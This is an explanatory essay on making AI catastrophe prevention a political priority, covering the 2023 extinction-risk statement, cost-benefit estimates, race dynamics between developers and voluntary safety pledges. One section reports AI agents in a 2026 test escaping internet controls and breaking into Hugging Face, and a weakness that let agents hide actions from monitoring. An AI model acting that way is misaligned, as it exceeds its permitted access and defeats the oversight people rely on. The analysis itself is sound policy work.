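# Preventing AI catastrophe as a political goal: whether to pursue it, how it ranks among public priorities, and by what means

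## What it means to make AI catastrophe a political priority

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The *Statement* said that lowering the chance that AI wipes out humanity should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks," and it gave nuclear war and pandemics as examples of those risks. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it by that day, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who had won a Turing Award for the work on neural networks behind modern AI, also signed, but the third, Yann LeCun of Meta, had not.

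The statement is as much about politics as about technology. People who accept it want governments, parties and voters to work to prevent an AI disaster much as they work on health, poverty relief or national security. Others think that the risk is too uncertain to plan around, that other needs come first, or that politicians would make matters worse. The dispute reached governments early. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), who opposed the statement, observed that 10 Downing Street had already invoked extinction risk and that a White House AI strategy document mentioned it.

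### What the statement leaves open

The statement is deliberately short, at 22 words. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He wanted signatures from people who shared a general worry but disagreed about the remedy. The short statement won him a very broad coalition, but it left open how high a priority prevention should be and how to achieve it.

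Signers and critics of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on AI extinction understood the word "priority" quite differently. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks asked for the level of effort that the world has put into reducing the risk of nuclear war. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, signed the statement, but in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, published two days after it appeared, he wrote that AI does not threaten human extinction at all. He had taken the text to mean that governments could spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar." Lazar and colleagues took global priorities to be humanity's most important and most urgent problems. They argued that extinction by AI did not look urgent beside a pandemic still under way and a war in Ukraine that had made nuclear conflict an imminent threat.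 Schneier quoted their argument with approval. People with much the same view of the danger thus ended up on opposite sides of the statement, largely because of this difference in interpretation.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war does little to settle the matter. Hendrycks himself remarked that the public was not thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, so an issue placed "alongside" them could as easily be a neglected one as a leading one.

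Opinion surveys can be vague in the same way. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience of a book talk at Harvard to rate their agreement with the statement, quoted word for word, on a five-point scale. Nearly everyone in that self-selected audience agreed. But respondents did not have to name a problem that should get less money or attention in exchange, and a person could agree while ranking AI tenth among public priorities.

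The second gap concerns action, on which proposals differ. Around the time of the statement, Altman favored government licenses for the makers of the largest models, and he and two colleagues proposed an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had organized an open letter two months earlier calling for a six-month pause in building the largest models. Its *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023) recommended treaties modeled on the agreements on nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons. The campaign group ControlAI goes further. Its web page *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk* presents the 2023 sentence alongside a demand to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Several leading companies are trying to build superintelligence.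 A prohibition would stop them, whereas licenses would let the leading companies continue under supervision.

Lazar and colleagues argued that if the executives who signed really believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut their data centers and hand everything to governments. Since the executives did not do this, Lazar and colleagues inferred that most signers probably thought the danger was some way off. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because an executive who fears a rival's model more than his own could sign sincerely and keep building. He would then want government to impose a rule that binds his rivals as well as himself.

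### Which disasters count

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss includes futures in which people survive but never regain a say over what happens to them. The probability question in the Harvard survey, which Kestin and Soares adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, likewise covers both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species."

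*Catastrophic AI risk* is a wider class that covers every AI-caused disaster with mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control, including the existential ones. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give an example of a catastrophic but not existential risk in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*. If a military built AI into an autonomous nuclear strike system and the software malfunctioned, millions might die even without a superintelligence. They think flawed and fairly unintelligent systems are more likely to cause such a disaster.

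Whether the goal is to prevent extinction or catastrophe more broadly affects who might support it. Richards and colleagues deny that extinction by a rogue superintelligence should be a global priority, but they regard mass death from the misuse of less advanced AI as a real possibility. Schneier doubts extinction but still wants governments to worry about catastrophe. Finding the extinction scenarios far-fetched is therefore a reason to describe the political goal differently, but not by itself a reason to drop it.

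Three routes to catastrophe come up most often:

- Loss of control: humans can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, which is how a United Nations scientific panel put it in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.
- Engineered weapons: people use AI to make weapons they could not have made unaided, with bioweapons the example that Hendrycks gave reporters, as Bova (2023) noted in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*.
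- Seizure of power: a company, a government or a small group uses AI to gain a dominance that nobody else can undo.

The Center for AI Safety's list of ways to lose control of AI includes systems that pursue badly specified objectives, drift from their original goals, seek power or resist shutdown. Lazar and colleagues worry far more about the people who own AI systems than about the systems themselves. They also see a conflict between the routes, because rules that industry leaders propose against a future rogue AI could entrench those same leaders. Most proposals for prevention aim at *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a few companies make. A government that licensed only those companies might lower the first risk but raise the third.

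### What a priority uses up

A *political priority* is a goal that gets scarce public resources, which distinguishes it from a good intention. Richards and colleagues note that governments pass only so many laws a year, that funding has to go to the problems society singles out, and that attention is limited because people take cues from one another about what to worry about. They offer asteroid strikes as a comparison. Everyone accepts that a large asteroid could end civilization, but governments spend little on the problem because the chance is low and other problems are more urgent.

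Money is the easiest of these resources to divide. A state can fund a testing institute or a research program without noticeably reducing its health budget.

Law-making time is harder to split, since a bill needs committee hearings, negotiation and votes. Preventing catastrophe competes for that time with other AI issues as well as with hospitals and taxes. The White House framework of March 2026 asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate Americans about AI. A policy analyst quoted in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) advised Democrats to look for ways to align their proposals with the framework. None of its five aims is to prevent mass deaths, so Congress could pass a large AI law that does almost nothing to prevent catastrophe.

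A campaign can win a lot of public attention in the week after a frightening incident and lose it the next month.

The last resource is politicians' willingness to take political risks, which budgets don't include. AP reports that President Trump regards the AI industry as critical to global competition and as an engine of the American stock market. An official who slowed that industry would risk blame for a falling market or for a Chinese lead. A *moratorium*, a temporary legal ban on some kind of AI development, would therefore require a great deal of political risk but very little public money. A grant program for safety research would require a lot of public money but little political risk. People agree so easily to "make it a priority" partly because the phrase can mean either kind of policy.

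### Expected deaths and the value of a statistical life

Governments already have a method for comparing rare disasters with everyday dangers. Analysts multiply the probability of an event by the number of people it would kill to get the *expected deaths*. They then price reductions in expected deaths using the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), the amount a government considers worth spending to prevent one expected death. In the United States, the VSL is about $10 million or more.

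The figure is a rate for small risks spread over many people, not the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI-designed pathogen would kill one million people in some country, and that the chance of this over the next decade is 2%. Expected deaths are 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 20,000. A program of laboratory checks and model testing would lower the chance to 1.9%, a fall of 0.1 percentage points. The gain is

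0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths prevented,

and at $10 million each the program is worth up to $10 billion. If it costs $2 billion, it passes easily. But if the true fall is only 0.01 percentage points, the program is worth $1 billion and fails. Everything hangs on a small difference between two probabilities that nobody has observed.

Richards and colleagues raise a common objection when they compare the case for prioritizing extinction risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the calculation would always put extinction first. The objection is sound when the stakes are infinite, but it does not apply to the example above, where expected deaths are finite and a different estimate can reverse the verdict. A government that counts only the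 deaths of people now alive is always weighing finite stakes. Passing the test does not guarantee a place on the political agenda, and even a program worth five times its cost may never come to a vote.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack, the Washington Examiner reported in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). By late September, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable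 models for the second time since July, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) lists a halted model release that same month, and also reports critics' view that poor security at the companies explains many of the episodes. None of the episodes was a catastrophe, and they cannot be used to estimate the probability of one, but loss of control, previously a forecast, had now happened on a small scale. In the US midterm elections that November, AI was an issue mostly through local fights over data centers. Data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, according to CBS News' exit-poll report *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), while a Republican pollster found that AI in general drove the vote of 1%, according to Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). An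 issue can be one of many factors for a voter without deciding the vote, and opposing a nearby data center is different from fearing a catastrophe.

### Whether, and by what means

The first question is whether preventing AI catastrophe deserves political effort, and how much. The second is how governments, parties and citizens could pursue it. Answering one does not settle the other. Someone may think the danger is grave but doubt that any legislature can reduce it, and of two people who rank it equally high, one may want a treaty and the other a licensing office. Most of the political evidence so far is American, because the largest contests took place there, and it may be a poor guide to countries with other party systems or no AI industry of their own.

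People at one end of the debate would put prevention at or near the top of public priorities. AP reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has called AI development a national emergency and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute calls for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. Irreplaceable, a new group, wants to halt all frontier development, partly to give Congress time to write good law.

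Others want prevention to be one priority among several. This is the literal meaning of the 2023 statement, and Schneier thought he was signing it in that sense. This goal is consistent with measures that let the industry keep operating, such as federal safety standards, independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reporting.

On another view, preventing catastrophe needs no separate place on the political agenda because ordinary AI regulation would also prevent it. Richards and colleagues argue that work on surveillance, manipulation and military misuse also guards against more remote disasters. They expect that a dangerous AI would first have to pass visible checkpoints, such as a fully automated supply chain, each giving people a chance to intervene. Lazar and colleagues want institutions that reduce present risks and can take on new ones as knowledge improves. This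 position depends on warnings arriving early enough to act on, and on the same rules working against both present harms and catastrophe.

Finally, some would keep the matter out of politics. They may think the risk is negligible, or that it is real but companies and markets will handle it better than legislators. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) favors a market approach to AI disinformation, but readers can often spot that harm for themselves, which victims of an engineered pathogen could not do. Trump has encouraged "self-policing," and in September 2026 he and six technology executives signed an accord that consists largely of voluntary measures, including internal and external safety audits. The six included Altman and Amodei, who had both signed the sentence about a global priority three years earlier. Signing both is consistent,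 because the accord leaves room for later regulation.

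## Why prevention might need governments, and why they might do harm

An accord that leaves AI companies to police themselves can work if the companies have enough reason of their own to avoid a catastrophe. Lawsuits would destroy a company whose model killed a million people, and its executives don't want to die either. But those reasons may not outweigh the gains from moving fast. A factory owner breathes some of the smoke from his own chimney, but the town breathes far more of it, and he keeps all the profit. Economists call harm an *externality* when it falls on people outside a transaction and isn't reflected in the price.

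### What a developer gains and what it stands to lose

A developer that releases a model early wins customers, investors and staff who might otherwise have gone to a rival. If it cuts testing short to do so, it makes a catastrophe slightly more likely. If a catastrophe happens, the developer can lose at most everything it owns, and other people bear the rest of the loss. The developer therefore weighs its full gain against a small part of the harm, and may accept risks that the public would refuse.

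Some invented numbers show how wide the gap can be. Say that early release earns a firm $50 billion and raises the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. The firm is worth $1.4 trillion, so its expected loss is

0.0001 × $1.4 trillion = $0.14 billion.

For the 330 million people of the United States, the expected deaths are

0.0001 × 330 million = 33,000,

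and at a VSL of $10 million those deaths amount to a loss of $330 billion. The firm comes out almost $50 billion ahead, while the public bears a loss more than six times the firm's gain. On these figures the firm would profit from early release until the added risk reached about 3.6%. A government that counted the firm's $50 billion as the only benefit would draw the line at about 0.0015 percentage points, more than 2,000 times lower.

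The risk to the executives' own lives hardly makes up the difference. An executive who owns 1% of the firm gains $500 million from the early release. Even if he valued his life at $10 billion, a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing it is an expected loss of only $1 million.

The firm leaves benefits as well as harms out of its calculation, since users may value a model at far more than they pay for it. If they gained more than $280 billion from having it early, the release would be worth the risk to the public too. If the added risk were a thousandth as large, the public's expected loss would be only $0.33 billion, and the conflict would disappear. Some early releases may therefore be justified, but profit is a poor guide to which ones, because the firm would make the same choice whether the release was good or bad for everyone else.

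Courts can close only part of the gap. A disaster that killed one million people would do $10 trillion of damage at the same VSL, about seven times what the firm could pay, and after an extinction nobody would be left to bring a suit. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause by carelessness, but he doubts that liability alone is enough. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes him on this and agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

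### Why rivals might both want a rule

Competition adds a separate problem. Suppose two firms each choose whether to slow down for safety work or to race, with these invented profits in billions of dollars:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm slows** | Firm 60, rival 60 | Firm 10, rival 90 |
| **Firm races** | Firm 90, rival 10 | Firm 40, rival 40 |

The firm earns more by racing whether its rival slows (90 rather than 60) or races (40 rather than 10). The rival reasons the same way, so both race and earn 40, though each would have earned 60 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

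If a regulator imposes a $35 billion fine on any firm that races, racing earns a firm $55 billion against a rival that slows and $5 billion against one that races, while slowing still earns it $60 billion and $10 billion. Both firms therefore slow, neither pays the fine, and each earns $20 billion more than without the rule.

The table leaves out the deaths of outsiders. Racing costs the two firms $20 billion each because they duplicate spending, cut prices and botch releases. If their combined loss were zero, they would have no use for a rule, though the public might still need one. A limit that suits both firms may also be much too loose for everyone else.

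Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, contains a version of the argument based on safety rather than profit. The company argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." On this view, even a firm that cared only about the public would have to keep up. The reasoning holds only if the firm is more careful than its rivals, and every firm can believe that of itself.

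The game becomes more hopeful if the table's payoff for overtaking a slow rival is only 50, perhaps because customers shun reckless firms. Each firm would then do best to slow as long as the other did, and the firms would need proof of each other's conduct more than they needed fines. In September 2026, Amodei proposed supplying that proof through *embedded evaluators*, outside inspectors with lasting, employee-like access to a company. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls them the key step for verifying any promise to go slower. It adds that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Antitrust law is the likely obstacle, since competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Even companies that trusted one another might need a government's permission to slow down together.

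### The record of voluntary restraint

Companies have kept some of their promises. Fifteen of them made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden in 2023, and Apple joined the next year, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). One commitment was to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards, and OpenAI (2023) reported that it had founded the Frontier Model Forum with Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI also said it was setting up a team called Preparedness to work on catastrophic risks. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved the team, but OpenAI denied it. A forum requires little of a company, and a company can reorganize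 its own safety team whenever it likes.

Anthropic's pledge to pause was a much harder test. In September 2023 the company committed to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research group GovAI. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead," quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

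The pledge had always been weaker than it looked. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The company still promises to delay when it has a significant lead, or when all its closest competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when a pledge to pause would matter most.

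Still, Williams and Freund prefer the new policy on balance. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and promised regular public reports on risk. But they argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation. Amodei has since moved in that direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast companies may improve their models, and in particular how far they may let AI build its own successors.

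OpenAI's two pauses, which no law required, are the best evidence for self-restraint because they don't fit the simple race game. On August 18, 2026, the company announced that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. It was also building a monitoring system that would need 20% more computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. Sam Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime," quoted in ANI's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. The second pause, in September, lasted 11 days.

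But OpenAI alone decided when to stop, what to fix and when to resume. It resumed training on October 1 and disclosed this on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a pilot review earlier in the year, the research groups METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A two-week pause is also a small sacrifice, and nobody has yet seen a leading company pause for six months while a rival overtook it.

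Amodei's September essay asked for an industry-wide slowdown long enough for safety work to catch up. Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, the one step in his plan that a company can take alone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the essay but thought that research itself was unlikely to slow. The evaluators have since started work, but thezvi writes that the companies, which have trade secrets to protect, have not given them the full access they promised.

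The White House accord followed on September 29. (AP reports that Altman signed for OpenAI, while Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* names the company's president, Greg Brockman.) Each company that signed agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of all three. None of these four layers includes a level of risk at which a company must stop. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories also did not agree on a common auditor appointed by the government or a single method of testing. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but nobody can enforce it in court. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. In terms of the game,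 the accord may help companies trust one another, but it does not penalize them for racing.

AI companies have mostly kept the promises that required little sacrifice or that a rival matched. Anthropic withdrew the one that could have made it fall behind its competitors. This roughly fits the prisoner's dilemma, and it makes the case for law strongest where restraint would put a company at a disadvantage. But this record covers only three years and a handful of companies, and it contains no evidence of how they would have behaved under a statute.

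### Capture and concentrated power

Governments may not correct a market failure. Officials have careers to protect, and they too bear only a small part of the harm their mistakes cause.

One fear is *regulatory capture*, in which companies come to steer the agency that supervises them. Lazar and colleagues already suspected industry leaders of proposing rules that would entrench them, and the suspicion grew when Amodei called for a slower pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was ahead at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown favors whichever company is ahead. Compliance costs can also favor large companies. A cost of $100 million a year would barely affect a company with sales of $50 billion, but a start-up with sales of $100 million couldn't afford it.

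Lawmakers can address the start-up's problem by writing rules that apply only to frontier developers, and Anthropic recommends exempting smaller companies. A market leader's support for regulation doesn't prove that it is plotting to shut out competitors, since in the race game even honest leaders would want a rule. The duties a company lobbies for are better evidence of its motives. An auditor with the power to block releases would mainly burden the leaders, while a high license fee would mainly burden newcomers. Amodei's November proposals would fall mostly on frontier developers, including his own company, though a speed limit could also preserve the current ranking of companies. Once a law is in force, economists could count how many new firms reach the frontier and compare that with earlier years or with countries that have no such law. If new firms all but stopped reaching the frontier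 only where the law applied, the critics would have a strong case.

A related fear is that the power to prevent a catastrophe is itself dangerous. An agency that can block a model can also use that power to win concessions from the company that made it. The US government regulates AI companies and also buys from them, and the Cato Institute mentions calls in the summer of 2026 for it to invest in the leading ones. Cato also mentions a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. Under a licensing law, officials in such a dispute could hold up a company's next model until the company gave in. The few firms that held licenses would gain power too.

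However, power is concentrating even without licenses. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, argues that two American companies dominated the frontier in September 2026 and that the others would struggle to catch up. Lazar and colleagues conclude from their own warning that the public should have more say, including over whether anyone builds such systems at all. Legislators can limit the risk of abuse by offering a license to any firm that meets a published standard and by letting firms appeal to the courts. Audits and incident reports are less open to abuse because they give officials information but no veto, though without a veto officials can't stop a dangerous release. The best evidence on whether officials would abuse licensing would come from how they use the powers they already have. If they treated firms that had opposed them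 worse than other firms, and judges allowed it, that would count heavily against licensing.

### Rules that age, benefits that wait and rivals abroad

AI changes faster than legislatures do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The safety policy of his own company, Anthropic, shows how quickly rules can go out of date. Anthropic published nine versions of it between September 2023 and July 2026. Within 13 months it had doubled the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because teams were testing often rather than well. It had also decided that stricter safeguards weren't needed at the level it had first set for a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided. If Congress had written the 2023 version into law, companies might still be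 running tests that Anthropic had given up. A bad state law can also do harm outside that state. The Cato Institute warns that a law passed in California or New York could become national policy in practice, since a developer can't easily build a different model for each state.

The usual remedy is to put a general duty in the statute and let an agency update the tests. Anthropic made a similar change when it stopped listing fixed controls for future models and instead called for developers to argue strongly that their models are safe. But a vague duty gives officials more discretion, which makes capture and favoritism easier, and gives companies more room to comply only on paper. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game, and he notes that Anthropic already wrote one framework for California's AI safety law and keeps another for its real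 decisions. It would help to know how long regulators take to replace an outdated test and whether a report required by law has ever led a company to change or withhold a model.

Delaying AI also harms people who would have benefited from it sooner. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Regulators hear more about people harmed by bad products than about people who died waiting for good ones. How many people would die because of a given delay is a large, separate question, but the case for delay also depends on what it would achieve. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. He believes researchers could now use an extra year or two very well. If safety research stalled during a slowdown,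 the public would lose the benefits of faster progress and get little in return.

Finally, an American law does not bind a Chinese developer. Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins." Amodei shares part of this worry and opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would protect the American lead with controls on chip exports and better defenses against the theft of models. Alberto considers China too far behind for the United States to lose its lead by slowing down. Whether a given rule would endanger the lead depends on how many months ahead the United States is, how many months the rule would use up, and how far Chinese companies rely on copying American models, since companies that copy slow down when the leader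 does. If the lead were nine months, for example, audits that took six weeks would leave most of it intact, but a year's pause by the United States alone could eliminate it.

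## What a government should pay to lower the risk

Economists can estimate the cost of six weeks of audits, a year's pause or a program of safety research. To judge whether that cost is too high, a government needs to know how much its citizens value the lower risk. In theory, cost-benefit analysis can estimate this using the value of a statistical life (VSL).

### The rule and its break-even point

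At a VSL of $10 million, an average person would pay $10,000 to lower his own chance of death by 0.1 percentage points (0.001 × $10 million). A program that makes a catastrophe less likely gives every citizen this benefit at once. If the catastrophe would kill everyone in the country, the government should therefore spend whenever

cost < fall in probability × population × VSL.

For the 330 million people of the United States, a fall of 0.1 points prevents

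0.001 × 330 million = 330,000 expected deaths,

which at $10 million each is worth $3.3 trillion. The same formula gives the smallest fall in risk that would justify a given budget. For a program costing $400 billion, or about $1,200 per American, it is

$400 billion ÷ (330 million × $10 million) ≈ 0.00012,

or 0.012 percentage points. The program breaks even if it removes about 1 chance in 8,000 that everyone dies.

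A program can pass this test even if its last $100 billion achieves nothing. The right amount to spend is the level at which one more dollar would buy only a dollar's worth of safety.

### A program that passes

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the rule to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, counting only disasters that kill at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the coming century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. Spread evenly over ten decades, that is about 1.85% per decade. Such a disaster would kill at least five people in nine, so an American's risk of dying in one over the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times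 the risk of dying in a car accident. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimate the most speculative of the three, and other researchers dispute whether policy can be based on such numbers at all.

Their program would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. The items they list total about $320 billion, nearly all of it for pandemic defenses such as prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and a network that tests wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety research and governance would get at most $10 billion.

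To avoid overstating the benefit, Shulman and Thornley use a VSL of $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, and assume that only five in nine Americans would die in a catastrophe. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points then saves 181,500 lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion. They also *discount* the benefit, counting it for less because it comes later. At 7% a year for ten years, it falls to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. Their share, $517 billion, is enough to cover the cost, so Shulman and Thornley think the program can be justified without appealing to future generations.

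How far the program's benefits exceed its costs depends, however, on the value placed on a year of healthy life. At $100,000, the benefit is $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American health researchers often cite, the package as a whole would cost more than it is worth. Shulman and Thornley consider that threshold outdated and expect many of the individual measures to be worth their cost even at $50,000.

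Their weakest step is the estimate that the program would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that might, for all anyone knows, be ours, and claim that the program would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is a better estimate. But cutting a 1.85% risk by 0.1 points means preventing about one catastrophe in 18, and they offer no measurement to show that the program could do it.

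The case for spending is firmer for pandemics. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, and pandemics that bad come about once a century. Lowering the annual chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. Nobody can make the same calculation for AI, because there is no past rate of AI catastrophes to start from. So a government could accept most of the $400 billion program and remain unconvinced by the part on AI.

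Still, the AI part is small enough that it would not have to achieve much. Even on the cautious assumptions, $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 chance in 65,000. If Ord's 10% for AI is right and is spread evenly over the century, the research would have to remove only about 1/700 of this decade's AI risk. If his figure is ten times too high, it would have to remove about 1/70.

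### How large the budget should be

The economist Charles Jones asks how much to spend rather than whether a given program passes. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a typical person who divides an income between consumption, *c*, and spending on safety, *x*. After a period of ten years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(*x*), and if it doesn't, the danger is over. The person chooses *x* to make

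u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β × V

as large as possible. Here u(*c*) is the satisfaction from consuming now, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it for lying in the future. The best choice is the point at which giving up another dollar of consumption hurts exactly as much as the added chance of survival is worth. Jones turns this condition into a formula for *s*, the share of GDP to spend on safety:

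*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*.

The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The risk is δ, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If that value is $10 million, *v* is about 180 years of average American consumption. With a 1% risk and an effectiveness of 0.01, ηδ*v* = 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, which implies spending about 1.8% of GDP.

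The full model needs a curve for how risk responds to money, and Jones uses

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*).

Jones sets δ₀, the risk without any spending, at 1%. He assumes that spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, which he sets at one half. The parameter α controls how quickly the risk falls as spending rises, and he chooses it so that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. In slides for a talk on the paper, Jones (2025) restates this as a fall from 1% to 0.75%.

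With these inputs, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This budget is so much higher than 1.8% because η is 0.275, about 27 times the value in the rough calculation. Halving either the initial risk or the value of life reduces the budget to 8.3%. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, the budget falls to 5.9%.

The best budget is sometimes zero, because even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. In the model this happens if the initial risk, the removable share or the effectiveness of spending is a fifth of its baseline value. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs. These results depend on the ranges he chose. When he allowed initial risks of up to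 10%, only 13% of the runs gave zero.

In an interview with Stanford's business school, Jones recommended spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Gilson (2026) quotes him saying "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now."

But the budgets in the paper look too large by the simple rule. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years' GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which at $10 million a life is worth only $33,000 per person. This seems to be because Jones treats a sum that people would pay once as one that they would pay in each of the ten years. With an initial risk of 0.5%, for example, he values the removable part of the risk at 30% of one year's GDP, but his best budget of 8.3% a year adds up to 83% of a year's GDP.

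If so, the correction would cut the best budget at his baseline inputs to zero, because each of the first dollars would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The best budget would rise above zero at an initial risk of about 2.5%. At 5%, the lower of the two median answers he cites from a survey of AI researchers, spending several percent of GDP a year would be justified. So his conclusion that a purely selfish public might want to pay a lot can still hold, but only if the risk is higher or the spending more effective than in his baseline.

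### What the money would buy

Shulman and Thornley assume that spending $400 billion lowers the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, the same amount lowers it by just under 0.005 percentage points, about a twentieth as much. The programs differ, since Shulman and Thornley's is mostly about pandemics, and neither figure comes from data.

The table shows how much this matters by changing one input at a time in the simple example above, where a $400 billion program lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points and is worth $3.3 trillion.

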